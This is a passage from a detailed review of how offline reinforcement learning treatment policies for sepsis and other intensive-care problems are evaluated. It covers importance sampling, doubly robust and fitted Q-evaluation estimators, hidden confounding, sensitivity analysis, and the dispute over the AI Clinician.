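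Joining them is valid only if patients in the same state are alike. A patient who became stable after two litres of fluid must have the same prospects as one who became stable on a vasopressor, or else the state must record the difference. The function must also be flexible enough to represent the true Q-values, an assumption that Rhee notes nobody can fully check. The method also extrapolates where there are few records. Applied to the records with the two lucky survivors, fitted Q-evaluation would estimate the resulting policy's value at 85.5, as the learning algorithm did, although its true value is 19. It would give no warning of the error, whereas importance sampling would at least have shown a tiny effective sample size.

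Fitted Q-evaluation is still much better than using the learning algorithm's own Q-values, which come from a process that selects for high estimates. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that those Q-values showed an advantage for the policy 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did.

### Correcting the model with weighted errors

Doubly robust estimators combine the approaches. They begin with a model's prediction and then correct it, using the weighted errors that the model made on real patients. For a single decision,

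$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the model's estimate for withholding treatment is 100, but the true value is −40. A fresh set of records contains 2,000 patients in that state, of whom 100 went untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 20. Their returns average −40, which is 140 below the prediction. Averaging the weighted errors over all 2,000 patients gives −140, and adding this to the original estimate of 100 gives the correct value of −40. For a whole stay, the estimator applies the same correction at every decision.

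The name refers to a guarantee that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the model's predictions are right. In the example, the model was badly wrong, but accurate weights corrected the estimate. If the predictions had been correct, the errors would have averaged zero, and bad weights would not have made the estimate wrong.

But if the fresh records contain no untreated patients, nothing corrects the prediction and the estimate stays at 100. This matters for sepsis, where most weights are close to zero. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that a value of about 50 would mean no patient died, yet their model-based estimates reached 70. Some of that overestimate carried over into their doubly robust estimate, which was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors'. A weighted estimate without the model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy.

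### Estimating what clinicians would have done

In practice, researchers have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities from the records, and small errors multiply across steps. If doctors choose a treatment 70% of the time and the estimate is 64%, the weight for that step is about 9% too high. After 18 such steps, the patient's weight is about five times what it should be.

*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities, using a simple simulation in which a program moves around a map for 15 steps. Average errors as small as 0.06 could make the policy's estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

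They then used sepsis records to compare models of the doctors' behaviour. For each of 500 test states, they looked up how doctors had treated the most similar patients and measured how much of each model's probability was misplaced relative to those treatments (0 is a perfect match, 1 is a complete mismatch).

| Severity (SOFA score) | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
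| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

For the sickest patients, the neural network assigned over 40% of its probability to the wrong treatments, often with high confidence. The simpler nearest-neighbours method, which copies the treatment frequencies of similar patients, did much better. The comparison may have favoured this method because the reference probabilities were also built from similar patients, but a separate test favoured it too. The researchers split the records in two and treated the doctors' behaviour in one half as the "new" policy, so that its real results were known. Weighted importance sampling on the other half had a mean squared error of 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When the researchers deliberately made the split uneven, by placing half of the patients who never had vasopressors in the evaluation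 set, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

Adjusting a model's probabilities after training does not reliably help. In *Position*, a paper calling for a critical reassessment of the field, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, to a model of doctors' behaviour in sepsis, and the largest weights grew even larger. They also found that the model's errors tended to be greatest where its probabilities were smallest. Because a small probability in the denominator makes a large weight, the patients who count most in the estimate tend to have the least reliable weights.

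### Why the best of many estimates is too high

Researchers usually vary the settings to produce several policies, estimate each one's value and keep the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose every policy's true value is exactly 30, the same as the doctors' policy, and the estimates have independent errors of about 16 points. The highest of ten estimates will average about 55, and the highest of 100 about 70, even though none of the policies is better than the doctors'. In practice the estimates are based on the same patients, so their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller, though still present.

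New data can remove the bias from choosing the best-scoring model, as the AI Clinician's second database did for the choice among 500 models. But a second database could not make up for a small effective sample or a poor model of how the doctors in that database behaved.

Splitting the data helps less when the estimate comes from a model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still reported gains of around 60%, even with accurate models, random assignment in the historical data and separate samples for learning and evaluation. Many fitted models pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, so two models trained on different samples can share the same bias, and a search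 for the best decision will favour those that the bias makes look better than they are. Fitted Q-evaluation also uses a model to fill in missing outcomes, so the same warning applies to it.

To test how well the estimation methods pick a good policy, Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each one's real value. They then compared the true ranking of the policies with the estimated one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

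| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a fitted model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own Q-values | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the methods it combined, and the policy it ranked first sometimes scored more than 0.5 below the best policy on a scale from −1 to +1. All four evaluation methods were better at producing a shortlist than at picking a single policy, as each method's top five usually included the best policy or one almost as good.

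Estimation was easier here because the simulator had eight treatments instead of 25, its state included everything relevant, and the 10,000 recorded patients in each set had received treatments chosen at random, so no option was rare. Ranking policies is also easier than estimating their values accurately. Weighted importance sampling scored 0.74 on ranking even though its estimates for policies of positive value spread across almost the whole scale.

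### When random treatment beats the doctors

Luo and colleagues asked whether evaluations on real sepsis records could pass a simple sanity check. They compared ten policies: four from reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate doctors, and five naive rules, including random treatment, no treatment and the highest dose for everyone. They ran 17,550 evaluations across nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and repeated training runs.

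Under one reward, based on a standard early-warning score, the doctors' actual return was −4.39, where values closer to zero are better. Weighted importance sampling estimated the return of random treatment at −3.84. Random doses are not a believable improvement on the doctors' care, so the evaluation must be at fault. The doubly robust estimates were even less plausible. They placed all ten policies above −1.6 and put giving everyone the highest dose at −0.19, far better than the doctors. Weighted importance sampling had put that same rule at −4.62, worse than the doctors.

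The best algorithm also depended on the reward. The algorithm that ranked first most often under the early-warning reward was overtaken by another when the reward was survival alone, and under a third reward, imitating doctors ranked above all four reinforcement learning methods. Many published studies report only one or two measures and omit naive rules, so their readers cannot tell whether a policy is good or the measure is lenient. Luo and colleagues found some patient groups in which a learned policy beat imitation on nearly every measure, but with this many comparisons, a few such groups could arise by chance.

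Estimates from different methods can disagree by much more than the improvement a study claims. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) valued the clinicians' policy at 8.60 by weighted importance sampling, 17.76 by fitted Q-evaluation and 17.50 by a doubly robust method. The learned policy scored higher on all three, but by 0.66 at most. The clinicians' policy is the only one whose value can be checked against what happened to the patients. Its importance weights should all be 1, so the estimate of 8.60 should be close to the average return in the patient records. Unless the methods used different scales, the other two estimates were about double the true value.

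### What a credible estimate now requires

Researchers now have fairly concrete advice, but no agreed standard. The first recommendation is to use separate data for learning, selection and final evaluation. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts the learning algorithm to training outcomes and then weights the outcomes of held-out patients, which avoids inflation from selection. Doubly robust estimates also require separate data, because *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) shows that they overstate a policy's value if researchers use the same data to learn the policy.

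A study should also report its effective sample size and show the distribution of its weights, as Gottesman and colleagues urged in 2018. Rhee proposes relying on importance sampling only when the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients. This is demanding for sepsis, where a deterministic policy would have to match clinicians about 88% of the time at each of 18 decisions. Rhee derived the threshold from one registry and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere, but some such limit follows from the arithmetic. The 2019 guidelines therefore describe the method as likely to be most reliable for refining existing practice. Matsson and colleagues keep their policies close to existing practice by choosing only among the treatments that doctors give most often in each state.

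Agreement between two estimators is more informative when their errors are independent. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose treatments that doctors might give and a separate program to choose among them. On held-out patients, a doubly robust method estimated the gain over clinicians at 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation agreed. This is more evidence than the early studies offered. But both methods depend on a fitted model of outcomes, and when few patients carry much weight, the doubly robust correction is small or unstable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. An estimate from weighted outcomes alone, with an adequate effective sample size, would be a more independent check.

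Researchers should evaluate random treatment, no treatment and imitation of doctors the same way they evaluate the learned policy. If random doses score higher than the doctors' treatment, they should discard the evaluation rather than interpret its other results.

These checks do not test the largest assumption. In Rhee's fitted Q-evaluation, a learned stroke policy initially scored 0.0101 higher than physicians (p = 0.0002). Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the advantage to 0.0025, which was no longer statistically significant.

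## Do patients treated as the program advises survive because of the advice?

An agreement analysis compares patients whose care matched the learned policy with patients whose care did not. Differences in how ill patients were at the start also undermine this simpler kind of evidence, which researchers used as part of their case for the AI Clinician, the heparin program and the ventilator-weaning program.

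Researchers often plot the share of patients who died against the dose they received minus the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest at zero and rises on both sides, the curve is U-shaped. Doctors chose these doses after seeing the patients, so the curve is not the result of an experiment that randomly assigned patients too little, too much or the right amount, although it looks like one.

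### A U-shaped curve from a useless policy

Suppose the dose of some drug has no effect on anyone's survival. Of 2,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors give the mild patients a low dose, and 10% of them die. They give the severe patients a high dose, and 40% of them die. If a policy recommends the low dose for everyone, mortality will be 10% among patients whose care matched its advice and 40% among the rest. If it recommends the high dose for everyone, the two rates will be reversed, even though following either policy would not change how many patients die.

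That example has only one arm of the U, because nobody received less than the recommended dose. Both arms appear if the doctors give 200 of the severe patients the low dose, and the policy recommends the low dose for mild patients and either dose with equal probability for severe ones.

| Dose given, compared with advice | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100 | 40 | 40% |
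| Same | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| Higher | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Mortality is twice as high on either side of the recommended dose, even though the dose has no effect and the policy chose at random for every seriously ill patient. The difference arises because the mildly ill patients, who were likely to survive anyway, are all in the middle row. A policy that helped patients could produce the same plot, so the plot doesn't show whether a policy helps.

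Gottesman and colleagues showed that this happens with real sepsis records. The plots for their learned policy had the same U shape as the plots for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

Part of the explanation is that sicker patients get higher doses, so the curve for the no-treatment policy shows mortality rising with dose. The other policies' curves resemble it because of how researchers group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when each group holds a quarter of them, the typical dose in every group but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. In the AI Clinician's grid, for instance, the three lowest fluid levels are at or below 180 mL. A patient who received three litres appears at almost the same place on the plot whether the policy recommended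 100 mL or nothing. Unless a policy recommends the top level, a patient's position depends almost entirely on the dose the doctor gave.

Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to avoid the method, but it remained in use. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* describes a program that manages patients' breathing as they wake from general anaesthesia. The paper reports that outcomes were worse the more the clinicians' settings differed from the program's. That could mean the program's settings are better, or that patients who wake badly need unusual settings.

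### What the doctor saw and the records missed

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that are often related to the patient's chance of survival. This can distort estimates of a treatment's effect, a problem called confounding by indication (an indication is the medical reason for a treatment). In an example from the 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues, very sick patients receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful.

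If the records describe a doctor's reason for choosing a treatment well, researchers can adjust for it, but much of what doctors know never reaches the database. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, and that hospitals rarely code either. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the database may not include their other illnesses. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics to treat it, while also making death more likely. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, add that records can also lack how hard a patient seems to be struggling for breath, and lung complications such as bleeding into the chest.

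Two patients might match the woman with pneumonia on every recorded measurement, yet one is sitting up and talking while the other is grey and confused. So the doctor starts the second patient on a vasopressor at once, and she dies the next day. Their records are identical up to the treatment decision, so the vasopressor appears to have killed her.

Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in a case where doctors are fairly sure of the answer. They used three large intensive care databases to estimate the effect of mechanical ventilation on the patients who received it, adjusting for age, sex, SOFA score and physiological measurements. In all three, ventilation still appeared to raise mortality. Ventilators may well harm some patients, but doctors use them mainly when patients cannot breathe adequately without them, and few would believe that ventilation kills more of these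 patients than it saves. Hidden confounding is the likelier explanation. The evidence on fluids and vasopressors comes from the same kinds of records, but nobody knows the answer there in advance.

Hidden confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. When doctors and families decide to stop trying to prolong a patient's life, staff withdraw vasopressors and the patient dies soon after. The records then show a very sick patient who got less treatment and died. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients, but the records have no label for the change to comfort care, as Ren and Liao (2026) note in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. In studies they cite, the share of intensive care deaths that follow withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84%.

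Ren and Liao trained a program on MIMIC-III to predict doctors' doses from patients' measurements and earlier treatments. They then replaced each patient's lactate with progressively higher values and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises, but the program's combined fluid and vasopressor treatment fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the highest values. A second program, without access to earlier treatments, increased treatment by about 10%. Fitted Q-evaluation still scored the first program higher, at 65.29 against 63.43.

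Ren and Liao attribute the first program's behaviour to comfort care. Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without labels, and the two programs also differed in how they were trained. The example still shows why researchers cannot assume that treatments are a little better than they look in the records. Severity makes treatment look harmful, comfort care makes it look protective, and the balance between these effects may differ between hospitals.

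### What weighting can correct

The standard adjustment, inverse probability weighting, is importance sampling for a single decision. It weights each patient by one divided by the estimated probability, given the patient's records, of the treatment they received.

Suppose the drug still has no effect, but the doctors are less consistent and give the low dose to 900 of the 1,000 mild patients and 200 of the 1,000 severe ones. If the records show who was severely ill, each severe patient on the low dose gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, and each mild one gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. The weighted low-dose group then represents 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe patients, as does the weighted high-dose group, and the false difference disappears. The next table adds the case in which half of the severe patients, at either dose, look mild in the records.

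| What the records show | Mortality, low dose | Mortality, high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of every patient | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Half of the severe patients look mild | 19.8% | 35.5% |
| Nothing about severity | 15.5% | 36.7% |

Recognising half of the severe patients removes only about a quarter of the false difference. Researchers usually check the weighting by comparing the groups on the recorded measurements. In the middle row, this check would not reveal a problem, because the weighted groups would match perfectly on recorded severity.

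More patients would not help either. With 2,000 patients, the unadjusted difference of 21 points has a standard error of about two points. With 200,000, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, but the difference would still be 21 points even though the true effect is zero. Larger samples reduce errors due to chance, but they don't remove the bias from how doctors choose treatments, because doctors choose the same way for the additional patients. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to make that case.

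A sequence of decisions makes the problem much worse. Namkoong and colleagues give a simple example in which half of all patients will do well and half badly, whatever treatment they get. Doctors can partly sense which patients will do well, but this outlook isn't in the records. At each decision, they treat about 59% of patients with a good outlook and 41% of the others, so the odds of treatment are twice as high for the first group. Among patients treated at every decision, the ratio of good to bad outcomes is $2^{T/2}$ after $T$ decisions.

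| Decisions | Good outcomes among patients always treated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 18 (three days of care) | 99.8% |

The true figure is 50% in every row. Weighted importance sampling would give the wrong figures no matter how many patients the data included, because the patients who were always treated all have the same recorded history and therefore the same weight.

### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

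If researchers cannot remove hidden confounding, they can ask how much of it would overturn their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, begin by conceding that confounded records cannot determine a policy's value exactly, and calculate a range instead. They write $u$ for whatever the doctor knew and the records omit, and limit its influence with a number $\Gamma$ of at least 1:

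$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

Knowing $u$ can multiply or divide the odds of a treatment by at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose patients in some state had a 50% chance of getting a vasopressor, according to the records, and 80% of those who got it survived. With $\Gamma = 2$, any one patient's true chance could have been between one-third and two-thirds, so that patient's correct weight is between 1.5 and 3 instead of 2. Giving every death the largest weight and every survivor the smallest yields an estimated survival of 67%, while the opposite assignment yields 89%. If 60% of patients in that state survived under ordinary care, the vasopressor would still look better at this level of confounding.

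With five such decisions in a row, the largest possible weight is 32 times the smallest, and the same calculation gives a range of 11% to 99%, which is too wide to rule out anything of interest. Better methods narrow the range by adding assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that past treatment does not affect the hidden factors. That would be reasonable for a patient's income or a chronic illness missing from the records, but not for fluid that builds up in the lungs after earlier doses, if the doctor can hear it and the database does not show it. Even under assumptions of this kind, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that the range widens as the number of decisions grows.

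Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that hidden factors affect only one decision, whose place in the sequence is known. They tested their method in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, comparing policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Their $\Gamma$ compares the odds of treatment between two patients who look alike in the records, so its values are not interchangeable with those of Kallus and Zhou. They built in hidden confounding of strength $\Gamma = 5$, and their method could show that early antibiotics were better for any assumed strength up to 5.6. A cruder bound could show this only up to 1.75. Assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision is reasonable for a first dose of antibiotics given by an emergency doctor, when protocols guide later care. It is less reasonable for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust for days in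 response to what they see.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, applied a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding to sepsis records from MIMIC-III. To choose a plausible strength of confounding, they removed the recorded variables one at a time and measured how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. A limit of 1.42 covered 90% of the changes, and 2.48 covered 99%. For each strength, they then looked for the policy with the best worst-case value. When they allowed for no hidden confounding, the policy used an even mix of treatments. As they allowed for more, it left fewer patients untreated or on fluid alone and gave vasopressors to more.

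So the recommended treatment depends partly on the chosen limit on confounding, which cannot be estimated from the records. Comparing the hidden factor with recorded variables is a sensible way to set that limit, but a hidden factor such as a decision to move to comfort care could affect both the dose and the outcome far more than any single measurement does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more information when it is wide, but a narrow range is reassuring only if the limit was set high enough.

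Recording the missing information would be better than guessing how much it matters. Plečko and colleagues propose showing doctors pairs of patients in which the treated patient looks healthier in the records than the untreated one, and asking why. Since the recorded measurements suggest that the untreated patient needed the treatment more, the doctor's reason is probably something the database lacks. So far they have tried this only on partly simulated data, using clinical notes in place of the doctor's knowledge.

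### VentPilot's extra days off the ventilator

Agreement analysis still finds large differences in outcome. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues described VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. They developed it on 3,002 adults, using offline reinforcement learning and specialists' stated preferences, then tested it on the records of 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. These are days a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually counted over four weeks.

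The comparison was weighted to adjust for recorded differences, so it is better than a raw U-shaped plot. It shows that agreement with VentPilot is associated with faster recovery in two countries. It does not show that following the advice speeds recovery, because no patient's doctor was using it. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, suggests that agreement may be more common among patients who were easier to manage. A patient whose lungs are getting worse may need pressures and oxygen levels outside the usual range, and will also spend longer on the ventilator.

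Finding the same pattern at a second hospital makes chance or a local habit a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out confounding by indication. Doctors at both hospitals change the settings when a patient deteriorates, which would produce the pattern at both. VentPilot also scored higher than the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation, but that method relies on the same records and cannot correct for anything missing from them. The odds ratio that the OVISS study reported for its vasopressin rule may also reflect confounding.

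Two further analyses of the same records would help. The first would repeat the weighted comparison for a trivial policy, such as always choosing the most common settings. If patients who happened to match that policy also had several more days off the ventilator, the 5.0 and 3.1 days would be weak evidence that VentPilot's advice helps. The second would estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a retrospective comparison and call for clinical evaluation, which could measure what happens to patients when doctors receive the advice.

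## How much did the advice depend on choices made by the researchers?

To train a treatment program, researchers have to decide how to summarise a patient's condition, how long each block of time should be and what counts as a good result. There is often no strong medical reason to prefer one option. Yet these choices can change the recommended treatment for a large share of patients, even when the records and the algorithm stay the same.

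### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (February 2019) looked at the treatment such a program would recommend for an individual patient, instead of its average score. They did not yet have the AI Clinician's code, so they rebuilt the program from its published description. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. Their version also scored well, with an estimated value of 40 for its best policy and roughly 15 to 20 for the doctors. But it recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period in which one patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 much of the time.

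Jeter and colleagues blamed several design choices. The original program was rewarded only for survival, which did not directly link low blood pressure to the treatments that raise it. Its four-hour blocks could also hide a sudden fall in pressure. And under importance sampling, a policy can keep difficult cases from counting against its score by departing from what the doctors did in them. Jeter and colleagues also pointed to a figure in the original paper showing that, in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors' policy.

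The developers' reply in March settled some points. Komorowski and colleagues noted that the critics had built a different program using data from a different group of patients, so one patient's chart could not show what the AI Clinician would recommend. That patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests that something outside the records explained the case. By including only patients who received both treatments, the critics had also removed the decision of whether to start either one. They had calculated an implausible sepsis rate of 83.5% in the second database by leaving out more than 900,000 patients without sepsis. With those patients included, the rate was about 10.4%.

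The reply was weaker on the no-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that weighted importance sampling scores such a policy using only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But a policy that recommends a lot of vasopressor can still get its score from a few patients with short or mild illnesses.

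The researchers defended the survival reward by arguing that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. Responding to the concern that the program would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, they accepted that it might have learned some wrong decisions. They also disclosed a flaw in their plots of mortality against dose difference. The plots used each patient's average difference, so a patient who received a litre more than the program recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

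### Six survivors in one state

The developers also argued that the program avoids rare treatments and that its model of patients' progress fits the data. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined both claims in *Trajectory Inspection*. They ran the developers' published code on 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III and reproduced the AI Clinician much more closely than Jeter and colleagues had. They then picked out surprising recommendations, simulated what the model predicted would happen next, and compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

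One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had almost stopped fluids and vasopressors, were removing excess fluid with diuretics, and sent her home five days after the operation. The program recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg per kg per minute. In the training data, 161 patients in the same clinical state had received the most common treatment, very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of them lived. Only six had received the treatment the program chose, and all six lived. If both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The developers had required a treatment to have at least five cases, a minimum too low to exclude this one.

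In some states, the AI Clinician recommended treatments that doctors had rarely given, although Komorowski and colleagues had written that it "does not suggest rare decisions that were nearly never taken in real life". Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, which covered 26% of the training data. In those states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state, and their most common treatment 36% of the time. In 99 of the 100 states, the doctors' usual treatment included no vasopressor. The program recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. The AI Clinician's best-known recommendation, to use more vasopressor, may therefore come partly from very small samples.

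The model's fit was also worse than the averages suggested. Simulated stays lasted 14.51 blocks on average and real ones 14.42, but the model produced too many very short stays. The developers had cut off each record after 20 blocks and treated the patient as moving straight to survival or death. Because the model did not track how long a patient had been in intensive care, it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay and predicted that even critically ill patients might leave at any moment. Of the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were on a vasopressor in their last block, compared with 4.9% of real patients. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharging them from intensive care.

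### Too little for the sickest, too much for the mildly ill

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained made the opposite mistake. They recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, whom doctors almost always treat, so a neural network has to estimate how these patients would do without treatment by extrapolating from other untreated patients, most of whom were mildly ill and did well. If 60% of severe patients die despite intensive treatment, their average reward is −20, and the learned policy will withhold treatment if the network's estimate for leaving them untreated is any higher.

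Doctors rarely treat mildly ill patients intensively, so a few lucky survivors can make intensive treatment look best. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) found this mistake and its opposite in the same programs. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the programs were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. For the sickest patients, the programs rarely gave the highest doses of both treatments, though doctors commonly did.

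The advice also depended on which treatments the program could choose. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A program limited to fluids and vasopressors could similarly overuse them in patients who need a different antibiotic or an operation.

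### One setting changed at a time

Lu and colleagues tested how much a learned policy would change if researchers made slightly different but equally defensible choices. They used 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III and the same kind of network as Raghu and colleagues. Their baseline divided time into one-hour blocks, included a summary of the patient's history with earlier treatments, and based the reward on the change in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. They varied these settings one at a time, along with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

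The researchers also compared two standard networks for summarising a patient's history, LSTM and GRU. Both compress a sequence of measurements into a fixed-length list of numbers, and there is no medical reason to prefer either.

| Setting | Doctors | Program with LSTM | Program with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour blocks | 16% | 60% | 77% |
| One-hour blocks, earlier treatments left out | 16% | 100% | 99% |
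| Four-hour blocks | 26% | 71% | 83% |

The figures are the share of decisions that included a vasopressor. Replacing one network with the other raised that share by 17 percentage points. Lu and colleagues concluded that longer time blocks make the program more aggressive, but part of that increase occurs because a longer block is more likely to contain a dose. The doctors' share rose as well for the same reason.

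Leaving out earlier treatments had the largest effect. Suppose two patients have the same measurements today, but one has already received four litres of fluid. More fluid is riskier for her, her doctors are less likely to give it, and she is more likely to die. If the program has no record of the four litres, her death looks like the result of withholding fluid. Lu and colleagues note that three earlier sepsis studies using deep Q-networks had left out this history. But including it can cause other problems. In Ren and Liao's experiment, the program with access to earlier treatments was the one that reduced treatment as lactate rose.

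The random seed has no medical meaning, yet across five seeds the share of decisions in which the policy recommended no vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. The policies had similar estimated values, so the evaluation gave no reason to prefer one. Gottesman and colleagues had found similar variation when they sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time, and only 14% with 200 clusters. Policies choosing at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time. The comparison counts a neighbouring dose as a disagreement, but a doctor would still get different advice from most versions.

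Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many settings, then asking specialists to examine them and estimating their effects with more stable methods. Such agreement would rule out recommendations that depend on a particular random seed or network, but the remaining ones could still reflect a bias that every version learned from the same records.

### When the state already contains the treatment's effect

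Many studies average a patient's measurements over a block of time to get the state, and take the action from the doses given in the same block. If the woman with pneumonia has a MAP of 58 for the first half hour of a four-hour block and 68 for the rest, after she receives norepinephrine, her average is 67, so the state already includes the effect of the action.

An algorithm trained on such data can learn that vasopressors suit patients with a MAP of 67, and attribute the recovery to the patient's condition instead of the drug. Doctors also could not use the program as trained, because they need advice at the start of the block, before most of the measurements in that average exist. The AI Clinician's developers had found that delaying laboratory results by four hours made little difference, but their check did not cover blood pressure, which responds to a vasopressor within minutes.

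The usual correction pairs the measurements from one time block with the treatment in the next, so that the state meant to explain a treatment doesn't include its effects. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) adopts this alignment from earlier work by Tang's group.

However, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show that the correction can reverse cause and effect. Suppose the woman's blood pressure is normal for the first four hours and falls at hour 5. Ten minutes later she receives norepinephrine, and her blood pressure recovers. The corrected data pair the normal pressure in the first block with the norepinephrine in the second. The fall that prompted the drug appears only in the second block's measurements, so it looks like a result of the drug.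 Among MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues examined cases where a blood sugar measurement and the insulin change that followed it were in the same block. The order was reversed in more than 70% of these cases, and longer blocks made this more common.

Lu and colleagues had used a more careful method, which ends a block at the moment of treatment and moves later measurements into the next one. Frost and colleagues go further and keep the original decision times. They compared four-hour blocks with the original times in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies, using 30 virtual patients and decisions at irregular intervals. Every program trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original times. Fitted Q-evaluation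 on the resampled data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those the programs achieved.

The effect may not be the same size in sepsis. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may exaggerate the damage. But the evaluation is likely to fail in other settings too, because a test on distorted data cannot detect a distortion that the program learned from the same data.

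### Are shorter time steps better?

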